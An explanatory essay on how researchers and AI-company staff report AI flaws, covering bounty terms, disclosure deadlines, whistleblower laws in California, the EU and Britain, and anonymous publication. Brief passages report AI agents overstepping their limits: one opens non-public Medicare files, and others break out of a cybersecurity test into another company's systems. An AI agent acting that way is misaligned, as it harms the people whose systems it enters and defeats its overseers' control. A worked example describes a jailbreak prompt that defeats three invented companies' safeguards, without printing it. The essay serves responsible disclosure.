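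OpenAI opened a second public bounty in March 2026 for safety problems that aren't ordinary security bugs. Its announcement lists, for example, attacker-planted text that reliably takes control of a user's agent. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, but OpenAI periodically runs private bounties for them. Its private biology programme pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its test, up from $25,000. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

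According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's programme distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts reports of three. It directs reports of policy-breaking content to other channels.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main bounty | Infrastructure and code | Security bugs, and a separate bounty for some safety flaws | Security flaws in AI products |
| Jailbreaks | By email, outside the bounty | Private bounties | Some prompt attacks in the bounty; content problems go elsewhere |
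| Payment for a jailbreak | None promised | Up to $50,000 in the biology programme | Possible if the attack is in scope |
| Route to publication | Yes, after written confirmation | Yes, for security reports | Yes |
| Form accepts anonymous reports | Yes, in July 2025 | No | No |

The last two rows draw on the survey by Longpre and colleagues, who looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026.

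Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to a third party until it gives written permission. It refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines and sets no deadline of its own for answering. Taken literally, the request could stop a researcher from asking CERT/CC for help or telling a private reviewer which model has the flaw. Researchers can still report a similar flaw to another company, which Anthropic encourages.

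Anthropic's safe harbour is narrower than the one proposed in 2025. The company promises not to take legal action if, "in our sole determination", the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The clause doesn't mention account bans. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of models, although the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. It is therefore unclear whether someone who emails a jailbreak report gets any protection. It would be sensible to ask the company in writing before doing a lot of testing.

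In a 2024 copy of its bounty rules, OpenAI promises safe harbour for research that follows its guidelines, a prompt first response, and credit for the first person to report a flaw that leads to a change. Researchers should check that the current wording protects their accounts as well as protecting them from legal action.

Authors should also check for confidentiality agreements, especially in private programmes. CERT/CC advises reporters to consider the legal implications of such an agreement before they report a vulnerability. An author who signs one in return for a possible reward may lose the right to warn other developers.

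Anthropic pays only the first person to report a given flaw, so an author who spends two weeks consulting reviewers before reporting could lose the reward to someone who reports it sooner. If the company can fix the flaw, it is usually better to report it straight away and ask the reviewers about publication while the company works on the fix.

Some evidence should never go into an ordinary report. If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending them may be a crime, even as proof of a flaw. FLARE-AI screens for this at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, but few of the other systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave any guidance on it.

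### When the developer is the finder

AI companies also publish "outbound" policies for flaws they find in other people's software. These policies give outside researchers no rights, but they show how long the companies think a developer should have before a flaw is made public.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025) sets no fixed deadlines. OpenAI usually publishes with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, or if publication is essential to protect the public. By October 2026 the company had a five-stage plan for the growing number of bugs found by AI. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

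In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic shortens its earlier 90-day limit for reports from 1 January 2027 onward. It aims to share details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or once a patch is out, if that comes first. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days. If a vendor doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic plans to take the matter to an outside coordinator.

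Fixing software flaws seems to be much slower than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some reports were probably recent, and projects may have fixed flaws without telling the company.

Anthropic sets much firmer deadlines for others than it accepts for itself. It gives a software project 30 or 45 days, but asks people who find flaws in its own systems to wait for permission. There may be a reason for this with model flaws, which can take longer to fix than ordinary software bugs. But that reason is weak for infrastructure and code, which are covered by the bounty under which Anthropic asks researchers to wait.

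A developer can also be slow to tell people outside the software industry. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Its outbound policy doesn't set a time limit for a first notice.

Even a 90-day deadline wouldn't excuse this delay, because those days are for repairs and start when the affected party hears about the problem. Until the government heard, it had no reason to check what else the agent had reached or how it got in. OpenAI may have needed time to establish the facts, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

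### An invented flaw in three companies' models

Suppose an independent researcher finds that one prompt defeats the safeguards on models from three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. All three run their models on their own servers. The researcher chooses Transluce's limit of 60 days and sends this report to Alder:

> I tested your main chat model through the public website on 1 February 2027, from 14:00 to 16:00 UTC. One prompt made it give detailed help with attacks on computer networks, which violates your ban on assisting cyberattacks. The prompt worked in 184 of 200 attempts, using 20 different harmful requests. At least two other developers' models have the same flaw, and I am reporting it to them today. So that you can reproduce the flaw, I will send the prompt through any secure channel you choose. I plan to publish a summary without the prompt on 2 April. Please tell me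 by 19 March if you need more time, and why.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The tests are complete | Report to all three on the same day |
| 4 February | Alder acknowledges the report | Send Alder the prompt and ask for a named contact |
| 8 February | Birch wants a confidentiality agreement first; Cedar is silent | Decline to sign, and try a second address at Cedar |
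| 16 February | Cedar has been silent for 15 days | Ask CERT/CC for help |
| 22 February | CERT/CC takes the case and contacts Cedar | Move publication to 8 April, 45 days later |
| 10 March | Alder installs a filter | Test it again before calling the flaw fixed |
| 18 March | Birch shows a fix in testing and asks for 14 more days | Agree once, with CERT/CC, and move the date to 22 April |
| 22 April | Birch has installed its fix; Cedar is still silent | Publish the summary without the prompt |
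| 22 October | The review date arrives | Decide whether to release the prompt |

Telling Alder first might have produced a faster answer, but Alder could then have fixed its own model and announced the flaw before the other companies knew about it. The report to Alder doesn't name the other companies, because that would tell Alder about a competitor's weakness. Once all the companies have replied, the researcher can ask whether they are willing to talk to each other.

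Birch's confidentiality agreement might have prevented the researcher from publishing or from discussing the flaw with CERT/CC. The researcher instead promises by email to keep the prompt private until the publication date, and Birch accepts. If Birch had refused, the researcher could have sent the prompt anyway, since getting a fix to Birch's users matters more than continuing the conversation with Birch.

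CERT/CC might also have declined the case. The researcher could then have tried a national cybersecurity agency, or a cloud company that offers Cedar's model to its own customers.

After Alder installs its filter, the prompt works in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%, down from 92%. Somebody who tries it 12 times still has about an even chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The researcher tells Alder this and keeps withholding the prompt. If Alder has terms like Anthropic's, this is also the time to ask for written confirmation that publication can go ahead, because the researcher could lose the safe harbour by publishing without it.

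Birch's request for two more weeks is harder to judge, because the delay will protect Birch's users but leave Cedar's users without a warning during that time. The researcher agrees because Birch has shown a fix that nearly works. A company that only said it was "looking into it" would have a much weaker case. If criminals started using the prompt, the researcher would drop the schedule and publish a warning within days, still leaving out the prompt's wording.

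On 22 April the researcher has to decide whether to name Cedar. Naming it would show attackers where the prompt still works, but it would also alert customers to take precautions and might finally get the company to respond. Since the summary leaves out the prompt and the method for finding it, naming Cedar seems justified.

If Cedar still hasn't acted by October, the researcher could give the prompt only to vetted testers and set another review date.

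### Reporting without a name

An anonymous researcher could follow most of this timeline. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, three accepted anonymous reports: CERT/CC, the AI Incident Database and Anthropic's form. Anthropic has since closed the unpaid programme behind that form and now takes reports through its bounty programme, which also has a direct submission form. For other companies, the researcher can download a report from FLARE-AI and email it from a new account.

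The biggest practical loss is follow-up. An author who sends one message and disappears would miss Birch's request for two more weeks and couldn't tell Alder that its filter let some attempts through. Longpre and Appel wanted companies to provide a channel where anonymous testers could stay in touch throughout the repair, but noted that many offer only an email address. The author can provide part of such a channel by using a separate mailbox and telling the company how often somebody will read it.

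CERT/CC can also pass messages between an author and a developer. It credits reporters unless they ask it not to, so an author willing to trust its staff with their name could stay anonymous to the developer. This is often better than hiding from everybody, because the developer has someone to contact and the author doesn't have to answer it directly.

Anonymous authors will probably lose any reward. Anthropic tells bounty hunters to create test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to mark their requests with their HackerOne username. A pseudonym may be enough for that, but Anthropic also excludes people who are on American sanctions lists or live in sanctioned countries, and it can't check this without knowing who they are.

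Safe harbour is harder to use as well. If the company later identifies the tester from its own records and threatens to sue, the tester has to prove that they sent the report. The tester can prepare by writing a long random sentence, keeping it private and including its hash in the report. Revealing the sentence later would show that the same person wrote the sentence and the report, though the company could still argue that the tests broke its rules.

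A developer may be able to identify the author from the report. The exact time of a test helps engineers find it in the company's logs, which also show which account ran it. An author who needs to hide from the developer could give only the date, or ask someone else to reproduce the flaw and report that test instead. The other person should know before agreeing that the company may suspend their account.

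## What employees and contractors may lawfully say

Safe harbour protects outsiders who test a company's models. Employees and contractors have usually signed contracts that limit what they can say about their work. The researcher with the dangerous prompt may break one of these contracts just by telling someone other than a manager about it.

None of this is legal advice. What an employee or contractor may lawfully say depends on the country, the wording of the contract and small differences in the facts, so anyone considering disclosure should talk to an employment lawyer before sending anything.

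### What binds an insider

A confidentiality agreement usually still applies after the employee leaves. It would normally cover the prompt, the test results and any emails about a fix.

A non-disparagement clause bans criticism, even if every fact in it is already public. An employee who has kept every secret could still break the clause by writing that the company releases models too quickly. People often confuse these clauses with non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* uses "NDA" for a ban on criticism.

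AI companies also pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights. Equity "vests" once the employee has earned it. If the contract lets the company cancel vested equity or block its sale, the company can punish a former employee without going to court.

Trade-secret law can apply even without a contract. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method can easily qualify, but it is much harder to argue that the fact that a company skipped a safety test is a trade secret.

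The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law for giving a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection covers contractors as well as employees, but it doesn't cover publication.

The First Amendment gives employees and contractors of private companies little protection, because it restricts the American government, not private employers. Most private employers can dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids.

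### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

OpenAI used equity to enforce silence until 2024. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left that year, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and he refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says he had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and the right to warn the public.

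Vox reported in May 2024 that the agreement even barred people from admitting it existed. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, attribute the reversal to media coverage and note that the law offered little help.

The threat could work even if it wouldn't have held up in court, because an employee who doubted that the agreement was enforceable would still have had to risk a large part of their savings on being right. No one can know how many people signed and then kept quiet about something important.

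### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven, including Kokotajlo, signed by name, and six signed anonymously. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI were all anonymous.

The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. They also doubted that companies would police themselves. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes their view that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

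They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
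4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

Companies and lawmakers have only partly met these demands. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism for most former staff, but Google's contracts still contained one in 2026. California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal process, but not one that reaches an independent organisation. No major developer appears to have accepted the fourth demand in full.

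Open criticism has become more common. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic, several employees of leading AI companies spoke about the dangers under their own names. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, they included Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and Julie Steele at OpenAI, who said companies needed to slow down. As reported, they shared opinions rather than internal documents, which carries much less legal risk.

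### The appeal inside Google DeepMind

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, also spoke out that September, writing that he was worried AI would kill everyone. He left in early October over Google's military work. On 21 October he posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, which he said "forbids any criticism forever" and has no exception for legally protected disclosures.

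The same day, Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, told the BBC that she was also bound for life. Her interview prompted current British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

The appeal that followed was an internal discussion rather than a signed letter, so there is no public list of signatories. Dozens of employees took part on a messaging platform, and some posted a "1984" emoji. Two current employees spoke to the Washington Post anonymously because they feared action by the company.

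Their request is fairly narrow. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff asked Google to remove the clause from both existing and new contracts. One of the two told the Post that the public "deserves to know" about a fast-changing technology, and that warnings from staff are often the only way people find out about its harms.

On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave. Google didn't say whether it would amend existing contracts.

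Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that a promise not to enforce a clause leaves the clause in the contract. A later executive might decide to enforce it, and a cautious employee will probably follow it. The promise also covers only people who have left, so current staff are still bound.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

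Some secrecy protects the public, because a leaked internal report could give criminals a dangerous prompt and a list of products that are still vulnerable to it. California's lawmakers accepted this argument in SB 53, the state's AI safety law. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, developers may redact the safety documents the law requires them to publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

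Companies protect trade secrets for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that has spent heavily on a training method doesn't want a departing employee to publish it as part of a safety complaint.

Spider's Web notes that employees may also misjudge a risk, lack the wider context, or disagree with a decision the company is legally free to make. A company that expects every internal dispute to end up in a newspaper may tell fewer of its staff about problems, which would make them harder to catch.

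Google told LBC that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns internally and policies against retaliation (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Kirsch says he used a formal disclosure in September to object to the clause, and that nothing changed.

Critics of non-disparagement clauses can accept most of this. A confidentiality agreement already covers the prompt and the training method, so a non-disparagement clause protects no additional secrets. It only stops people from making negative statements, including ones that anyone could work out from public documents. The "Right to Warn" signatories had also agreed to protect trade secrets.

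Companies have a strong case for keeping working attacks and unfixed flaws confidential. They have a much weaker case when an employee discloses only the fact that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, and little case for a lifetime ban on criticism. Contracts rarely make these distinctions, so employees have to rely on whatever exceptions the law provides.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

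The whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A safety tester would probably qualify. An engineer on another team who saw the test results might not. However, an older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report legal violations. An analysis for the California Legislature lists contractors among the people removed from the bill's protections before it passed.

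Covered employees can report that the developer has broken the state's new AI safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk", if they have reasonable cause to believe it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or an AI escaping control.

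SB 53's catastrophic threshold leaves out many safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Concerns like hers would probably fall below the threshold.

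Employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The list doesn't include journalists or the public. The law doesn't define "federal authority", so it's unclear whether a member of Congress counts.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with protecting internal reports and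 making companies tell staff about their rights.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues and order the company to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

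According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the penalty for breaking California's whistleblower rules is only $10,000 per violation. That is half a percent of the $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo stood to lose. Other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each.

A protected report may also achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, which keeps sensitive details from attackers but means the public may never learn about the problem.

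### Reporting in the European Union and Britain

The EU's rules cover more people but depend more on a breach of the law. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models, or other AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. These people, who can include contractors, can report harmful practices or other violations of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

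Reports can be anonymous, and the reporter can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, also anonymously. People without a professional connection must use a separate complaints tool, which requires identification and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Someone who reports a problem on 1 February 2027 should get an acknowledgement by 10 February and, normally, feedback by early May.

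Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report AI Act violations from retaliation. Before that, the EU's reporting tool offered confidentiality, but legal protection wasn't automatic. The Directive requires countries to prohibit retaliation, provide for compensation and make employers prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. Each country applies it through its own law, so the details vary.

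Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects some public disclosures. A person can go public if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time allowed. They can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem.

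In Britain, where many DeepMind researchers work, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term, including Google's clause, to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several specified failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The Act also protects disclosures to journalists, but only under stricter conditions.

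The rest of the clause may still stand. An employee who calls a military contract immoral probably isn't making a protected disclosure, because that is an opinion about something that may be legal. One of the DeepMind employees doubted that the clause was enforceable and thought that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

### The American federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector AI staff. Federal protections for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception.

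Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Neither had become law by August 2026.

The bill would protect people who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had seen this coming and warned the government might have had no protection under current law, because the danger wasn't necessarily a legal violation.

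| | SB 53 (California) | EU rules for the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force; retaliation protection since August 2026 | Not law as of August 2026 |
| Who | Employees who handle critical safety risks | People with a work connection to the company | AI employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors |
| Subjects | Catastrophic risk, or violations of the state's AI safety rules | Violations of the AI Act | Legal violations, and substantial and specific dangers |
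| Recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people in the company | The company, authorities including the AI Office; the public under conditions | Government bodies and people in the company |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, inside large developers | Yes, through the AI Office's tool | The bill seems to create no channel of its own |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

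### The same facts sent to three places

Suppose Alder, the invented company with the flawed chat model, is based in California and large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. In its published safety framework, the company promises to test every new model for help with cyberattacks before release. A safety tester discovers that managers released the latest model without running those tests. The tester has the internal schedule, with the tests marked "skipped", and also knows that the dangerous prompt works on the new model.

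The tester could send the Attorney General a two-page account and the schedule. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so skipping the tests is itself a violation, and the tester doesn't have to show that the model could kill 50 people. If Alder fires the tester for reporting this, the tester can sue. The tester leaves out the prompt because it isn't needed to prove that Alder skipped the tests.

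If the tester gives the same account and schedule to a journalist, SB 53 doesn't protect the tester. Alder could dismiss the tester and sue for breach of confidentiality. The journalist can promise not to name the tester, but that promise doesn't limit what Alder can do if it identifies the tester some other way.

Posting the same facts as a white paper on a preprint server, which publishes papers before peer review, protects the tester no more than going to the newspaper. It is probably riskier, because a newspaper's editor or lawyer might have removed details that were confidential or pointed to the source. Leaving off the name may not help either, if readers can recognize the author's writing style.

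The result depends on the tester's job and location. The last row of the table assumes that skipping the tests also broke the AI Act.

| Who has the facts | Report to an authority | Journalist or preprint server |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester in California | SB 53 protects it | No protection under SB 53 |
| Engineer on another team in California | Section 1102.5 probably protects it, because Alder broke the law | Probably no protection |
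| Contractor in California | No protection under SB 53, but federal law allows a confidential report to include trade secrets | Probably no protection |
| Employee in Alder's Berlin office | The Whistleblower Directive protects it | Protected only if the conditions for going public are met |

Reporting to the Attorney General first wouldn't make a later white paper safe. If the tester reports in February and publishes in April, Alder could dismiss the tester in May and say the paper was the reason. SB 53 lets a company defend itself by proving it had a legitimate, independent reason for the dismissal, and breaking a confidentiality agreement might well be one.

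An employee may have to choose between a report that the law protects and a publication that is more likely to lead to change. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements after press coverage, and Google promised not to enforce its clause after a former employee spoke to the BBC. Neither company was responding to a regulator's order.

The tester can partly avoid this problem if public documents contain most of the relevant facts. SB 53 requires Alder to publish its safety framework and, when it releases a model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. If those summaries omit the cyberattack tests, the tester could point out the gap in a white paper without using the internal schedule. The paper would reveal no secrets, but Alder could still object under a non-disparagement clause or dismiss the tester for writing it. A researcher who had never worked for Alder could publish the same comparison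 without either risk, and might find the gap without the tester's help.

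## Deciding whether to publish without a name

The safety tester at Alder, the fictional company that skipped its promised cyberattack tests, may decide to publish despite having little legal protection. Leaving the paper unsigned could then be the tester's best remaining defence. The researcher with the dangerous prompt might also leave a paper unsigned to keep their job. Both have to decide who, if anyone, should know their identity.

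### Who knows the author

Neither a fully anonymous author nor a pseudonymous one has to tell anybody who they are. *The Ethics of Posting* distinguishes a lasting pseudonym from a "burner" account, which earns little or no reputation and is abandoned after serving a single purpose. A brand-new account that publishes a white paper is closer to a burner, even if it has a realistic name.

Authors can also reveal their names to just a few people, or only to a journal's editor. A group can publish a statement that only some of its members sign by name, as with the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024. An organisation, such as a newspaper or research institute, can also publish an unnamed source's claims and stake its own reputation on them.

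| Form | Who knows the name | Who might have to reveal it | Who answers questions and corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous to everyone | Nobody else | The website or email provider, if its records lead to the author | Nobody, unless the author keeps a mailbox open |
| Pseudonymous | Usually nobody else | The same companies | The author, under the invented name |
| Known to an editor | The editor, and perhaps the publisher | The journal | The editor, who passes questions to the author |
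| Some signatories unnamed | Whoever collected the signatures, and perhaps the other signatories | Any of them | The named signatories |
| An organisation vouches for the source | The staff who dealt with the source | The organisation, though some countries protect journalists' sources | The organisation |

A court can't make people reveal an author's name if they never knew it. An editor who knows only the author's email address can reveal only that, although the employer's lawyers may then seek the name from the email provider. People who do know the name can also reveal it by accident.

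### What conferences and preprint servers allow

Authors sometimes mistake double-blind review for anonymity. It hides authors' names from reviewers, but readers normally see them once the review is over.

ICLR, a machine learning conference, publishes rejected papers along with their authors' names. For its 2027 conference, it plans to tell authors its decisions on 9 December 2026 and then reveal the names on every submission. ICLR deletes papers withdrawn before the September deadline, but if a paper is withdrawn after that, it reveals the names immediately and keeps the paper online permanently. An author who submits a paper about an employer in September and has second thoughts in October would therefore stay anonymous longer by not withdrawing it.

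ICLR handles its papers through OpenReview, where every author needs a profile. According to *Signing up for OpenReview*, authors must enter their full name as they want it to appear in publications. Someone with a Gmail address may wait up to two weeks for approval. A homepage that shows the author's name, affiliation and email address speeds this up, but a social media account under a screen name doesn't count. Independent researchers can register, but they must say who they are.

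The preprint server arXiv requires an author list and accepts "no anonymous submissions", according to its *Policies for Format Requirements*. Under its rules on *Identity and Affiliation*, it can permanently suspend people who misrepresent who they are or where they work, whatever their reason. The rules don't mention pseudonyms, but using an invented name would probably count as misrepresentation. A friend can't easily post the paper either, because arXiv's *Submission Guidelines* expect authors to submit their own work, with limited exceptions. Authors also grant arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the paper, so an author who later regrets signing can't simply have it taken down.

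AfricArXiv, a smaller server, has a *Policy on Pseudonymous Submissions for Scholars at Risk*. Researchers within its African scope who face a credible personal risk can ask to use a pseudonym if they prove their legal identity to the server in confidence. Most AI safety authors couldn't use this policy, but a larger server could adopt a similar one.

### What journals and forums allow

A US climate journal asked the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, about publishing unsigned papers after "gag orders" on the Environmental Protection Agency. COPE supported the idea in principle, as long as the editors knew who the authors were. It also wanted the editors to explain the situation to readers and be willing to pass on relevant questions.

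Journals are much less sympathetic to ordinary trouble at work. In another case, two authors wanted to use pseudonyms because they had done the research outside their company's office hours. The COPE members who answered all opposed it and would reserve pseudonyms for people who could face something like arrest or violence. The journal's lawyers said a dispute with an employer wouldn't be an acceptable reason, which would rule out a pseudonym for the Alder tester.

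Other editors might accept the tester's reasons. According to Science Editor, the Council of Science Editors would let a journal publish anonymously in extremely rare cases, including when the author credibly fears losing a job. In a case that COPE discussed, a publisher agreed to an unsigned article under exceptional circumstances. The concerns included possible damage to the author's career. The publisher wouldn't support another unsigned article without a risk assessment.

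Because policies differ so much, an author should ask the editor about publishing without a name before submitting, in general terms and from an email address that doesn't contain their name. Using a false name without telling the editor is risky. When a publisher discovered two authors who had done this two years after publication, COPE suggested that the journal consider issuing a correction with their real names.

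The Journal of Controversial Ideas is far more permissive. Authors who don't want to be identified give only an email address, and the journal assigns them a pseudonym if it accepts the paper. The editors may therefore never learn who wrote it, a looser arrangement than COPE advises. Authors must also agree not to hold the journal legally responsible if their identity becomes known.

The Journal of Controversial Ideas has subject rules that would exclude many sensitive safety papers. It refuses information that could pose a material danger, such as instructions for making biological weapons, and asks authors not to denounce individuals or groups. An argument that a popular approach to alignment can't work might suit the journal well. The rules would exclude the dangerous prompt, and probably a paper about Alder's conduct too.

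Online forums ask for the least identifying information. LessWrong, where much of the debate about alignment takes place, asks new users for a username, an email address and a password, according to the *LessWrong FAQ*. The Effective Altruism Forum also accepts pseudonyms and prohibits users from revealing anonymous members' real names.

According to Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, the Effective Altruism Forum's moderators can look up the IP address that even an anonymous post came from, which may help identify its author. They promise to do this only in cases such as suspected ban evasion or a severe safety concern, and never to share the address. But they may publicly explain why they banned someone, even if the explanation threatens that person's anonymity. They may also delete posts they consider information hazards.

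### Reasons to leave the name off

The philosopher Peter Singer (2021), who co-edits the Journal of Controversial Ideas, argues that pseudonyms have become necessary even in liberal democracies, because authors can face personal abuse, death threats and irreversible damage to their careers. Career damage is probably the most common of these worries in AI safety. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a researcher who angers one of them has few others to work for.

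The Journal of Controversial Ideas also hopes that pseudonyms will help readers focus on the argument. A junior researcher with a good objection to a famous colleague's theory might get a fairer hearing, and a famous author might get less undeserved praise. But this works only if the paper contains everything readers need to judge it, as a proof does. If readers don't know who wrote a paper, they can't check its statement that Alder skipped its tests.

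An anonymous author can also add a name later, after changing jobs or once the law improves, but can't take back a name that has been published. Anyone who may eventually want credit should publish a hash of a private signed statement with the paper, since otherwise somebody else could claim to have written the paper.

### Reasons to sign

The Conversation's *The Journal of Controversial Ideas* objects that pseudonymous publication hides the author's motives, conflicts of interest and worldview. For example, the person accusing Alder of skipping its tests could work for a competitor or have bet that Alder's shares would fall. An anonymous author can deny having any such interest, but readers can't check the denial.

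An unsigned paper also does little for a career. The author can't easily list it on a CV or cite it in a grant application, and a good reputation earned under a pseudonym stays with the pseudonym unless the author reveals the connection.

Signing a paper also makes someone answerable for its mistakes. ICLR's organisers think authors who ask people to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to stand behind it publicly, even if it is rejected. They consider this especially valuable now that people can use AI tools to produce what looks like a research paper without being able to verify its claims. This is a good reason for a conference with too few reviewers to require names, but a weaker reason to sign a two-page warning that needs no peer review.

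The strongest objection to anonymity may be that it lets people lie with little risk to themselves. In *An update to our policies on revealing personal information*, the Effective Altruism Forum's moderators said they would start replying to anonymous accusations that came without evidence, to point out that anyone could have written them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers skipped promised tests before 200 of 1,000 model releases. If people have to sign their papers, insiders expose 6 of these cases in one paper each, and 2 other papers make false accusations. If people can publish anonymously, insiders expose 20 cases in one paper each, and 16 other papers make false accusations. Anonymity lowers the share of papers that are true from 75% to 56%, but the public hears about more than three times as many real failures.

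Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anyone can check the accusations. A regulator who can check one a day will confirm 20 real failures in 36 days, which is an excellent use of the time. If nobody can check them, readers know only that each accusation is slightly more likely to be true than false, and 16 innocent companies have to defend themselves against an accuser they can't question.

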